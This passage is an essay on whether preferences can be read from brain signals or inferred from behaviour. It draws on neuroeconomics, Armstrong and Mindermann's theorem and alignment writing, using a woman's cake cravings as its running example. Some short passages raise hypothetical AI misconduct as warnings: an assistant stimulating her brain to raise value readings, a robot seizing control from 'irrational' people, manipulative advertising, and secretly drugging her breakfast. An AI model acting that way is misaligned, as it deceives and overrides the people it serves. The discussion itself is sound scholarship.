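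Evidence from other species is less consistent. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats chose between goods as before when researchers switched off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex. The same group had found the same result when they switched off the outer part. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, got the opposite result in mice, whose choices between juices became erratic. In people, *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023) reports recordings from epilepsy patients who stated how much they valued snacks. Activity rose with stated value in the orbitofrontal cortex but also at many other sites, so any value signal in the human brain may not have a single location.

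In a WashU Medicine announcement, Padoa-Schioppa made the bolder claim that the circuit is responsible whenever people choose according to subjective preferences, and said that it probably even helps them decide whom to marry. The monkeys chose thousands of times between two drinks, with the amounts shown as coloured squares. Choosing a spouse is very different, and it isn't obvious that the result extends even to Ana, whose desire for cake competes with a resolution.

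### The case against a common currency

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that brains usually assign values to options. They define value as a single number for an item's worth, on one scale for all kinds of goods, so that someone could compare an apple with an hour of free time. The number would also be *cardinal*, meaning that each option would have an amount of value that didn't depend on the alternatives.

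Their most general objection is that nobody can measure value separately from choice. Suppose scientists found neurons whose firing matched a monkey's preferences perfectly. To show that these neurons encode value, the scientists would need a case in which the monkey's preference differed from the value and the neurons tracked the value. But they can infer the value only from the monkey's choices. Choices also reflect other influences, such as a tendency to press the same button again, and experimenters can change people's preferences just by drawing their attention to an item. If all of these influences counted as part of value, the theory could not explain behaviour, because it would fit any behaviour at all.

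This objection weakens the encoding claim less than it weakens neuroeconomics, because the encoding claim is about preferences rather than value. Neurons that tracked a preference perfectly would be good evidence for the claim whether or not anyone called them value neurons. But if they also tracked button-pressing habits, they might represent only what the animal was about to do, which can differ from what it preferred. Ana's doctor, for example, thinks she would prefer not to do what she does each evening.

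*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) suggests a partial solution. Monkeys offered two juices in sequence tended to favour the second. Recordings linked this bias to the stage at which the brain compares values, after it has assigned them, and a further bias towards the preferred juice arose even later. Measured by neural activity, both biases reduced the value the monkeys got from their choices. So a neural measure of value can conflict with a choice, as Hayden and Niv require. But researchers first identified those neurons by matching their activity to choices, and they have to assume that the earlier signal is the monkey's real valuation and the later change is a mistake. This is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann describe, applied to stages of brain processing.

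Hayden and Niv also argue that the signals may instead represent something that rises and falls with value. Valuable things attract attention and make animals move more vigorously, and animals plan different actions for different rewards. McGinty, Rangel and Newsome (2016), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Value Signals Depend on Fixation Location during Free Viewing*, found that the signals vary with where a monkey is looking. Most neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relationship with value, and some fire less as value rises. In a 1999 experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that the brain has already compared the rewards by the time these neurons fire.

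Honeybees show that a signal can correlate with value even when nothing calculates the total value. Scouts looking for a new nest site check only three or four of about twenty relevant features, and they judge even those badly. Each scout advertises its site if it seems good enough, and scouts for different sites compete for followers until one site wins. Although no bee has added up a site's merits, an observer would find that the advertising correlates weakly with the site's quality.

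Brains may use shortcuts too. Hayden and Niv's main example is the *priority heuristic*, which the psychologists Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006. A person choosing between two gambles first compares their worst outcomes. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she picks the gamble with the better worst outcome. Otherwise she compares the chances of the worst outcomes, and if those differ by at least 10 percentage points, she picks the gamble with the lower chance. If they don't, she picks the gamble with the larger prize.

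Suppose someone compares three gambles in pairs. X offers a 30 per cent chance of €50, Y a 36 per cent chance of €45 and Z a 42 per cent chance of €40. Each pays nothing otherwise, so their worst outcomes are the same. The chances in X and Y are too close to matter to her, so she picks X for its larger prize, and she picks Y over Z for the same reason. But the chances in X and Z differ by 12 percentage points, so she picks Z for its better chance. Her choices form a circle, which no utility function can produce. Hayden and Niv add that heuristics fit people's responses to Bernoulli's game better than utility does. To explain those responses, the utility of extra money would have to fall so quickly that the same curve wouldn't fit people's other choices.

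The brain could also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In *reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, some methods directly adjust the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. In one of these, the actor-critic method, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward to expect in the current situation. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that leads to more reward than predicted, and less likely to repeat one that leads to less. Suppose four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up giving them weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always takes the third action. No other policy would earn more juice, but the weights don't show that the fourth action was just as good as the third or that the second was better than the first.

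People sometimes choose as if they had learned which option to pick in a given pair rather than what each option is worth. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options won money more often and which of two others lost money less often. When they then had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to take the losing one, which had been the better pick in its pair but was worth less.

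Hayden and Niv deny only that valuation is the usual way of choosing. They accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, perhaps when two options are close and the choice matters, that experimenters can estimate values roughly, and that some effects of context could come from neurons adapting to a range of values. They also describe a test that could count against their view. If neurons responded to two novel offers of 0.1 ml of juice together as they did to one offer of 0.2 ml, and kept doing so after exposure alone had changed the animal's preference, attention or movement would be a much less plausible explanation for the responses. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tested whether the signals add up in this way.

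The stimulation experiments answer part of their case. They show that the activity of these neurons contributes to choices, and a signal that only recorded the outcome of a comparison would not explain why the current shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range. But the experiments worked because the neurons don't have a fixed scale. The same firing rate stands for a large amount of juice in one session and a small amount in another. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, found that changing the range doesn't change monkeys' preferences, so some later stage must correct for the change in scale. A scientist reading the neurons would have to make the same correction. The evidence therefore supports the claim that these neurons encode value in simple choices between juices, but it doesn't establish a common currency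 for everything Ana cares about.

### Wanting and liking

Hayden and Niv's definition of value covers only what the psychologist Kent Berridge calls *wanting*, an animal's motivation to pursue something. Berridge distinguishes wanting from *liking*, the pleasure of having the thing. People usually want what they like, so the difference is easy to miss, but Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson found ways to separate the two.

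Berridge and Robinson judged how much rats liked a taste from the rats' facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do. In 1989, they reported on rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger that many researchers then thought produced pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved beside their food, but when sugar solution entered their mouths, they showed as much liking as before in their facial reactions. In a later study, mice with unusually high dopamine went after sweet food more eagerly than ordinary mice but did not seem to enjoy it more. Robinson and Berridge have argued since 1993 that addictive drugs make the wanting system more sensitive, so that an addict can crave a drug intensely while getting less and less pleasure from it.

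Facial reactions are an indirect measure of pleasure, and nobody knows how closely a rat's lip-licking corresponds to what a person enjoys. But wanting and liking responses do diverge, and that alone makes it hard to infer a preference from brain signals. Ana's wanting signal might be higher for an evening with cake, while her liking signal is higher for an evening without it, because the cake disappoints her and she sleeps badly. Her brain would then encode both rankings. An economist predicting her purchases would use the wanting signal, while a friend planning a pleasant evening for her would give more weight to the liking signal.

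People often prefer things for reasons other than pleasure, so wanting something without enjoying it isn't necessarily a malfunction. A marathon runner may dislike most of the training and still prefer to do it, and she wouldn't want it replaced with something more enjoyable. Such cases weaken the argument for identifying preference with liking. Further measurements of the wanting or liking signal can't decide which of them is the preference, because the disagreement is about what the word "preference" should cover.

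### How a mind divides up the possibilities

A value signal has to represent the value of something, and reinforcement learning suggests two places to look for values: the reward that an outcome brings, and the expected value of an action that may lead to it. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that values can also lie in the *state space*, the set of situations that an agent distinguishes from one another. Distinctions between situations also mattered in the case of Erna, the guest who wouldn't take the last apple. She looked inconsistent only because the observer described her options too coarsely.

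Suppose Ana's mind sorts evenings only into those with cake and those without, while her sister's mind also distinguishes cake eaten alone from cake shared with the family. A scanner might measure the same value for "cake" in both brains. Yet the sister can care about company in a way that Ana cannot, at least while Ana is choosing, because Ana's mind has no separate category for shared cake to which it could assign a value. Minds can make only a limited number of distinctions, so it makes sense for them to make more where the differences matter. Someone who divides her colleagues into the useful and the useless has revealed something about her values before she assigns a number to either group.

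A fine distinction can be just a tool for thinking and doesn't always express a value. A wine merchant may learn to tell vintages apart to pass an exam and care nothing about the differences. Judgements of the form "I would prefer this" may therefore still need a number somewhere. But a list of numbers would be of little use to a scientist who didn't know how Ana's mind divided up the evenings they applied to.

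### Valence and shards

Two accounts from writers on AI alignment start from how the brain learns but differ on whether it has a single value signal. In a series of posts that began in 2023, Steven Byrnes uses *valence* for a number that the brain attaches to whatever thought is active. A thought with positive valence persists, and if it is a plan, the person tends to carry it out. The brain drops a thought with negative valence and tries another. Past rewards have trained the brain to assign these numbers. Byrnes distinguishes valence from pleasure, so it is closer to wanting than to liking.

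Because valence belongs to thoughts, the same evening can have several values. "Cake with coffee" may be positive for Ana and "breaking my promise again" negative, although both describe what she will do at eight o'clock. Her wish to be someone who doesn't crave cake is another thought with its own valence. This accounts for her change of mind, since she has different thoughts in the morning and in the evening. Even a perfect record of valence would not rank outcomes unless somebody chose which description of each outcome counts. Byrnes's account is based on a broad reading of neuroscience and remains a hypothesis. The juice experiments fit it, but they would also fit a brain that valued juices and had no general signal for thoughts.

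In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner explain human values without relying on a central number. They suggest that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, making them more likely to run again in similar circumstances. When a toddler drinks some juice and likes it, the reward strengthens the computations that made her reach for the glass. Over time, these computations grow into what Pope and Turner call a *shard* of value, which influences her plans whenever juice seems to be within reach. A person has many shards, and what she does depends on which ones are active and how strongly each favours a plan. The smell of the bakery might activate one of Ana's shards, and thinking about her health might activate another.

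Shard theory fits well with Hayden and Niv's suggestion that brains learn policies directly, and it explains why preferences vary with the situation. But unless researchers can say in advance which shards a person has, they can explain any behaviour afterwards by adding another, a weakness that Byrnes's account partly shares. Artificial networks offer a limited check. In 2023, Turner and several colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They identified eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the network went by altering them. So at least one learning system has acquired a goal that researchers can locate and that guides it only in some situations, but nobody has similarly identified a shard in a human brain.

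If Pope and Turner's shard theory is right, the encoding claim could be true of each shard even if nothing in the brain encodes Ana's overall preference. That would explain why her doctor and her baker can both identify something real.

### Reading Ana's brain

Suppose scientists solve the technical problems and give Ana's AI assistant a scanner that continuously measures how much value her brain assigns to each option. As in the earlier calculation, feeling well tomorrow scores higher in the morning and cake scores higher in the evening.

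The scanner would have real advantages over watching what Ana buys, because the assistant would learn things that her behaviour leaves unclear. If the reading for cake were low while she ate it, she would probably be eating out of habit, and the baker's explanation would look weak. The scanner could also show whether the petrol drinker values petrol or gin, and whether a polite guest still wants the largest apple. It could even detect a preference that Ana was too embarrassed to mention.

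But a high evening reading wouldn't show whether the doctor or the baker was right, because the doctor would say the scanner had measured only the craving. The assistant would also need to know whether to count wanting or liking, and which description of the evening the numbers applied to. Ana's brain might not have produced some of the numbers until a question prompted it to, and a reading of 10 in Ana needn't mean the same as a reading of 10 in her daughter.

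Treating the reading as the goal is also dangerous. Ballesta and colleagues raised the apparent value of a juice by passing a current through a monkey's brain, without improving the juice. An assistant whose task was to keep Ana's readings high could do the same to her, and the scanner would indicate that she was getting what she preferred.

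## Why observation does not single out a preference

An assistant that watched Ana for long enough might learn to predict every resolution she makes and every slice of cake she eats. It would still have to infer what she wants from her behaviour, a task that computer scientists call *inverse reinforcement learning*. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* points out that under the strictest version of this assumption, which allows for no mistakes, people who buy lottery tickets or drive without seat belts must see some value in doing so. Allowing for laziness, bias and poor foresight makes a model more realistic, but then more sets of values fit the same behaviour.

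Armstrong and Mindermann showed that if an observer assumes nothing about the mistakes people make, every reward function fits everything a person does.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows every situation Ana could be in, what Ana could do there and how likely each result would be. The observer also knows Ana's complete policy π, so she can predict the outcome of any experiment on Ana. Her task is to split π into a planner p and a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A pair is *compatible* with Ana's behaviour if p(R) = π.

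To prove this, let R be any reward function, and let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair is compatible. Since R could have been any reward function, Ana's behaviour doesn't rule any out.

An observer might reject a planner that ignores its input as a trick, because it makes Ana's wants irrelevant to what she does. To do so, the observer has to assume that people's wants influence their actions, and also needs some idea of how. Those assumptions may well be right, but the observer didn't learn them from Ana's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

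Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves Ana's ranking unchanged, so not knowing the scale of her rewards does no harm. Her behaviour in one setting may reveal little about what she wants in another, but more observation can solve that problem. More observation doesn't help here, because the observer already knows what Ana would do in every setting.

The table gives five ways of splitting up Ana's policy, with the rewards for what she does in the evening.

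| Reading | Eating | Abstaining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake, chooses well | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Wants to avoid cake, always chooses the worst | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing, eats by reflex | 0 | 0 | Produces π whatever the rewards |
| Wants to abstain, is weak-willed | 0.5 | 0.8 | Discounts for delay, then picks the highest |
| The weak-willed reading with its signs reversed | −0.5 | −0.8 | Reverses the signs, discounts for delay, then picks the highest |

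The weak-willed reading uses the earlier values of 10 for cake and 16 for feeling well, divided by 20 so that they fit between −1 and 1. With the same discounting, Ana still resolves in the morning to abstain and eats the cake in the evening. An observer who thinks Ana always chooses the best option can explain the morning too, by giving the resolution itself a reward of 1. An observer who thinks she always chooses the worst can do so by giving it a reward of −1.

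Reversing the signs gives the strangest reading, in which Ana wants cake, aims each morning for the evening she would like least, and is too impatient to carry out that plan. Her behavior is exactly the same as the weak-willed Ana's.

An assistant that picked the wrong reading of Ana's behaviour could do real harm. Suppose it has to decide whether she gets cake tonight, and knows only that the rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it serves cake when cake is worth −1 to her and an evening without it is worth 1, she loses 2. She loses the same amount if those values are reversed and it withholds the cake. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, no policy can guarantee a better result, because some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour will always make the expected loss at least half the worst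 possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. By this measure, the odd readings of Ana are about as simple as any reading can be. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to reject the reading in which she always chooses what she wants least, though most people would expect it to rule that reading out.

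Suppose the shortest program for Ana's whole policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair generates the policy. If the instruction to do this takes 100 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits, since otherwise there would be a shorter program for the policy. The reflex reading consists of the 1,000,000-bit program, an instruction to produce the policy whatever the rewards are, and a reward function that is always zero. If the instruction and reward function take 200 bits, this reading is 1,000,200 bits long, within 300 bits of the minimum. The reading on which Ana wants cake and chooses well is almost as short, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.

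A realistic reading also has to generate the policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it contains more than the policy, because it has to specify which of Ana's acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Ana's policy would include the price she pays for chocolate after thinking of a high number. It wouldn't include how much of that price is due to bias, or why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

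People also disagree about how to explain behaviour and which choices are rational. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choices in a well-known gambling puzzle were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A realistic reading of Ana therefore depends on who makes it as well as on her.

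The reading with reversed signs doesn't depend on any of this. Turning a realistic reading into its opposite takes two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple, and an observer who prefers simple explanations can't even tell whether Ana loves cake or hates it.

These results depend on the choice of programming language. One could design a language in which the weak-willed reading is the single symbol 0 and every other reading is extremely long. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same reading differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that produce the odd readings add at most a small number of bits. They leave how small to intuition.

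The restriction is plausible, since ordinary programming languages can express the operations in a few lines. With it, Armstrong and Mindermann prove rigorously that the odd readings are nearly as simple as possible and that reversing the signs adds little complexity, but both results follow almost directly from the definition. They only conjecture that realistic readings are more complex. To prove that, they would need a precise definition of a realistic reading, and anyone who had one would have solved most of the original problem.

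Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help much. A measure could count running time, but the reflex reading takes little longer to run than the policy. It could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude the three readings that put all the complexity in one of them. But it would still allow a reading in which Ana eats by reflex on weekdays and chooses well at weekends, so the observer would be no closer to knowing what she wants.

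### What a brain scan would rule out

The obvious reply is that the theorem covers only what Ana does. Two people can do the same thing through different processes, and a brain scan might show which process is hers. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and give an example from poker.

Alice has a full house in a poker game, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could read her program would know which one she has. If she wants money, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is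 above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

However, the reader would have to know which variable stands for the chance of winning. Neurons don't come with names, as a program's variables do, so scientists would have to work out what a pattern of activity represents from its causes and effects.

Suppose they could do this for Ana, and found that her brain compares an evening with cake to an evening without it before she acts. They could reject the reflex reading, because its planner ignores the rewards and so has no use for the comparison. They could also reject the reading in which she always chooses the worst option, unless they found a process that identified the better option and then avoided it.

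The reading with reversed signs is harder to eliminate. An observer could call Ana's brain signal for cake "dislike" and say that she picks whatever she dislikes most. No measurement would contradict him, because he has changed only the labels. But the two extra minus signs wouldn't correspond to anything in Ana's brain, and scientists could reasonably require each part of an explanation to match a real process. Biologists apply this standard when they explain kidneys, without any view about what kidneys ought to do. So a scan, together with ordinary scientific standards, would resolve much of the problem the theorem raises.

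The doctor and the baker could agree that one process in Ana's brain makes plans and another produces cravings, and still disagree about which to call the goal and which to call the error.

A mechanic can call a stuck valve faulty because the manufacturer designed it to open, but nobody designed Ana. Evolution shaped her brain, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human goals differ from evolution's. Few people would call Ana's use of contraception a malfunction.

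The scientists could ask Ana which process reflects her preferences, but they would have to make a normative assumption about how much her answer should count. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are only partly aware of their own biases.

### Which part of a person is the agent

So far the observer has assumed that the agent is Ana, the whole person, but the boundary could be drawn elsewhere. If the agent is the whole person, eating the cake is something the agent does, and the observer has to explain it as a want or a mistake. If the agent is only Ana's planning process, the craving is part of its surroundings. This agent wants to abstain and plans sensibly, but the craving often overpowers it, so the observer can explain eating the cake as bad luck instead of a mistake.

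A scan can show that some parts of the brain are more closely connected than others, which may make some boundaries more natural. But the planning process and the whole body are both reasonable units to study. Which of them an assistant should serve is again a question about whose wants matter.

The observer also has to choose a level of detail. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* responds to Armstrong's later plan for combining a person's attitudes into one utility function. It argues that human values appear only in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. An AI system trained only to predict people will tend to move toward more detailed descriptions, because they improve its predictions. In the extreme case, it would simulate each of Ana's neurons and predict her perfectly without any variable for what she wants.

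A commenter on that post objected that travellers can learn the values of people in foreign countries reasonably well if they make an honest effort, even though different brains also represent things differently. The commenter also saw no harm in a system that translated a person's values into lower-level terms. The reply was that the level of description matters in new situations. With today's medicine, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep her body as it is may make all the same choices. If artificial organs became better than natural ones, the first might happily replace her own, while the second would refuse.

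Unlike a system that only watches, travellers can ask questions, and they already describe people in terms of hopes, fears and mistakes. Their success is good evidence that someone who starts with roughly the right concepts can learn other people's preferences, but it doesn't show that a system could get those concepts from prediction alone.

### Inferring wants and weaknesses together

In practice, researchers can limit the kinds of mistakes a model allows and infer the rest from the data. Evans and colleagues did this in 2015. Their model includes many possible agents, which differ in what they believe, how much they like each place to eat, how steeply they discount the future, how random their choices are and whether they foresee that they will change their minds later. The model calculates how likely each agent would be to behave as observed and updates the probability of each agent accordingly.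 An agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is the action's expected utility as the agent sees it. If α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably it picks the action with the highest U.

We can apply the method to Ana by treating her morning resolution as a choice and setting α to 0.5. One hypothesis is that she doesn't discount the future, values cake at 10 and feeling well at 8, and sometimes slips. She would then resolve to abstain with probability 0.27 and eat the cake with probability 0.73, so she would do both on the same day with probability of about 0.20. The other hypothesis is that she values cake at 10 and feeling well at 16 but discounts hyperbolically. She would then resolve to abstain with probability 0.54 and eat the cake with probability 0.73, so the probability of such a day is about 0.40. If the two hypotheses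 start out equally likely, five such days make the second more than 30 times as likely as the first.

Ana's behaviour is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that she just prefers cake and is careless about her resolutions. But a third hypothesis uses the same numbers and the same discounting as the second, and counts caring more about what is near as part of what Ana wants. It also gives each day a probability of about 0.40, so further observation will never favour either of these last two hypotheses over the other.

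Evans and colleagues get a definite answer because their model treats discounting as a bias and the undiscounted numbers as the preference. They also exclude negative values of α, which would allow agents who seek out what they want least. These are sensible normative assumptions, and the researchers tested whether other people share them. They showed 120 people an agent who had previously gone to a vegetarian café but now went into a doughnut shop on the way there, or an agent who took a longer route that avoided the shop. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that the agent was giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

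When the researchers gave other participants no background and asked them to explain in their own words, people more often mentioned a mistaken belief or a simple liking for one shop. The three kinds of explanation that the model rated most plausible were also the participants' top three.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw the agent who had ended up twice at a doughnut shop and once at the café. Of these, 54 per cent thought that the agent preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. The experiments show that people readily explain choices by temptation, but give little evidence that they agree on what the tempted person prefers. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a standard other than human judgement to evaluate such algorithms.

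In 2019, Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming particular ones, a project that Shah discussed on the podcast AXRP (2020). They still had to assume either that the planner was close to rational to begin with, or that the reward was already known in some examples, from which the system could learn the planner. For Ana, the second assumption would require someone to decide first what she wanted on some of her evenings. Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the approximations needed to learn it reduced performance by more than the learning improved it.

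Knowing the right planner may not be enough to identify a preference. Suppose the observer knows that Ana discounts hyperbolically, and sets the value of cake at 10. Her resolution shows that feeling well is worth more than 15 to her, and her eating the cake shows that it is worth less than 20. Having a friend lock the cake away, at an inconvenience to Ana of 7, would be worth doing if feeling well were worth 19, but not if it were worth 16. Her resolutions and what she does in the evenings alone don't show which value is right. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, whose 2024 paper on non-exponential discounting contains the gym membership example, found that even an observer who knows how such agents discount usually can't learn enough from their behaviour to work out which policy would be best for them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have instead tried to get people to express their preferences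 in a way that fits the system's model.

A wrong assumption matters more when a system can act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot serving people's preferences as well as possible would take control away from anyone it considered irrational. An assistant that was sure Ana's evening choices were mistakes would have a reason to lock up the cake, whatever she told it at eight o'clock.

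### Whether any preference is left over

Some readers of Armstrong's later work argue for a stronger conclusion, that a preference exists only in the AI system's model of a person. On this view, once designers have chosen how to model Ana and infer her values, there is no further fact about what she really wants that the system could get right or wrong.

Charlie Steiner developed this idea in a series of posts called *Reducing Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they try hard to maximise it. People usually apply this to value learning by warning that a system will pursue an imperfect estimate of our true values and drift away from them. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner proposes a picture without true values, in which we can only compare inferred values with each other. The old arguments then become arguments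 about how different sets of inferred values diverge. A system can still behave badly, for instance by modelling people in a way they would disapprove of.

The theorem alone doesn't support this conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the problem as a failure to tell the true decomposition of a person's policy from false ones, which makes sense only if there is a true one. A fact can exist even if nobody can discover it by observation. Inferring that there is no further fact about what Ana wants because observation can't show it requires another premise, such as the interpretivist view that having a preference is just being interpretable in a certain way. Arguments about the boundary of the agent and the right level of description give that premise some support but don't prove it.

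Manipulation is a hard test for Steiner's picture. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the product. If Ana starts buying a brand of cake after such a campaign, she may be rational and now want it, or she may want what she always wanted and the campaign has overridden her judgement. Both readings predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her actions lead to much worse results by that reward function. This definition works only if something determines what her reward function is.

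Even if Ana has no true values, Steiner can still compare the model that fitted her before the campaign with the one that fits her now, and ask which she would want others to use. But a system has to infer her answer from a model too, and a thorough enough campaign could change that answer. Steiner admits that his standard is self-referential and thinks this is acceptable. It may be acceptable if the system can't choose which of Ana's answers to count.

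The theorem leaves some room for optimism, because people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Nearly everyone would say that the man who drank petrol from a gin bottle didn't want petrol. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, and they hope that researchers can find a small set of these to build into AI systems.

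Such agreement would give a system something to check its model against, even if Steiner is right. "Recieve" is a misspelling only because of the shared habits of English speakers, but anyone who writes it has still made a mistake. Similarly, a model in which Ana secretly hates everything she seeks would be wrong by a standard that nearly everyone accepts.

But people agree most about cases like the petrol, where the man himself would say he had made a mistake as soon as he tasted it. They agree much less about Ana, who may defend the cake while she is eating it. Agreement among onlookers can also be worthless. In 1851, the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away were suffering from a mental illness. Agreement among slaveholders, however wide, could not justify counting the wish for freedom as an error.

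## How preferences depend on the body and the surroundings

A scientist with a complete scan of Ana's brain would still need a standard for deciding which of Ana's acts are mistakes, and might also need facts about the world outside her brain. The dependence claim says that two people with identical brains have identical preferences, which implies that the scientist wouldn't need those outside facts. We can test the claim by holding a brain fixed, changing something around it and asking whether the preference changes too.

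The dependence claim is false if Ana's surroundings help determine what her preference is about, or if they are part of the preference itself. Nobody disputes that her surroundings have shaped her brain over the years, and this is consistent with the claim.

### What a want is about

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks, tastes and behaves like water, consists of other elements. Everyone on Earth has an exact duplicate there. The year is 1750, so nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" means something different on each planet, because people on Earth use the word for H₂O and their twins use it for the other liquid, which philosophers call twater.

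The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* describes how Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended the argument about words to beliefs and desires. If Ana asked for water on Earth in 1750, she would want H₂O, and her twin would want twater. If someone secretly gave Ana twater, she would drink it happily without getting what she wanted. Human bodies are mostly water, so no twin could be an exact duplicate, but Burge found an example that avoids this problem.

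Larry believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints, and he would accept a doctor's correction. Burge compares him with a second Larry, who has the same body and the same experiences but lives among people who also use "arthritis" for certain pains outside the joints. The second Larry's belief is true, but it is about a different condition, called tharthritis. If each Larry told an AI assistant to give €100 to arthritis research, a project on thigh pain would satisfy the second Larry's request but not the first's, although their brains are the same.

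*Content externalism* is the view that the surroundings partly determine what a mental state is about. If it is true of preferences, the dependence claim is false, and so is the recovery claim, which implies the dependence claim.

Larry's preference can depend on things outside him and still be in him. Donald Davidson pointed out that a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sunburn is on the skin. In the same way, some pattern in Larry's brain could represent his preference, as the encoding claim says, while the way doctors talk determines what that pattern represents.

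Tim Crane disputed Burge's description of the case, arguing that both Larrys have the same dispositions and therefore the same concept, tharthritis. Experimental philosophers object more generally that intuitions about such stories vary between cultures.

Another reply accepts the intuitions but denies that they apply to everything in a person's mind. The two Larrys might both have the same want, for research on whatever the doctors around them call arthritis. Philosophers call what they share *narrow content*. Jerry Fodor defined it as a function that takes a person's surroundings and returns what the thought is about. Ana and her twin have the same function, which returns water on Earth and twater on Twin Earth. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that this function isn't really content, because it has no truth conditions apart from particular surroundings.

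Similarly, a narrow preference doesn't specify what would satisfy it. The dependence claim may well be true of narrow preferences, but they wouldn't be enough for an assistant to determine where to send Larry's money. Both sides can agree that the assistant would also need information about how people around him use the word.

### Wants that match nothing in the world

In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considers people who want things that, unlike arthritis, may exist only in their own model of the world.

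Wentworth starts with an idealised person who chooses whichever act has the highest expected utility. Her utility depends mostly on *latent variables*, which are things she infers from what she sees and hears but doesn't observe directly, such as a friend's happiness. If Z stands for the latent variables and M for her model of the world, she chooses the act a that maximises E[u(Z) | a, M], the utility she expects from a according to M. But she wants her friend to be happy, not just to believe that her friend is happy. The difficulty for Wentworth is that someone might care in the same way about the happiness of ghosts, even though ghosts don't exist.

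Suppose Ana believes that cake fills her body with toxins. She infers the level from her headaches, and on a bad morning she puts it at 8 out of 10. She wants the level as low as possible. Her assistant has a more accurate model of her body, in which late nights cause the headaches and nothing behaves like Ana's toxins. The assistant is considering three plans.

| Plan | Toxin level Ana's model predicts | Level she would infer afterwards | Effect in the assistant's model |
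|---|---|---|---|
| Juice fast | 2 | 8 | Headaches continue |
| Earlier bedtime | 8 | 3 | Most headaches stop |
| Secret painkiller | 8 | 1 | Pain stops, late nights continue |

If the assistant uses Ana's model, it orders the juice, which doesn't help. If it tries to minimise the toxin level she will infer, it puts a painkiller in her breakfast, although she wanted to be free of toxins and not just to feel that she was. The assistant's own model predicts her headaches best, but it doesn't include toxins, so the assistant can't use it to rank the plans by their effect on them. Ana's preference makes sense only within a model that predicts badly.

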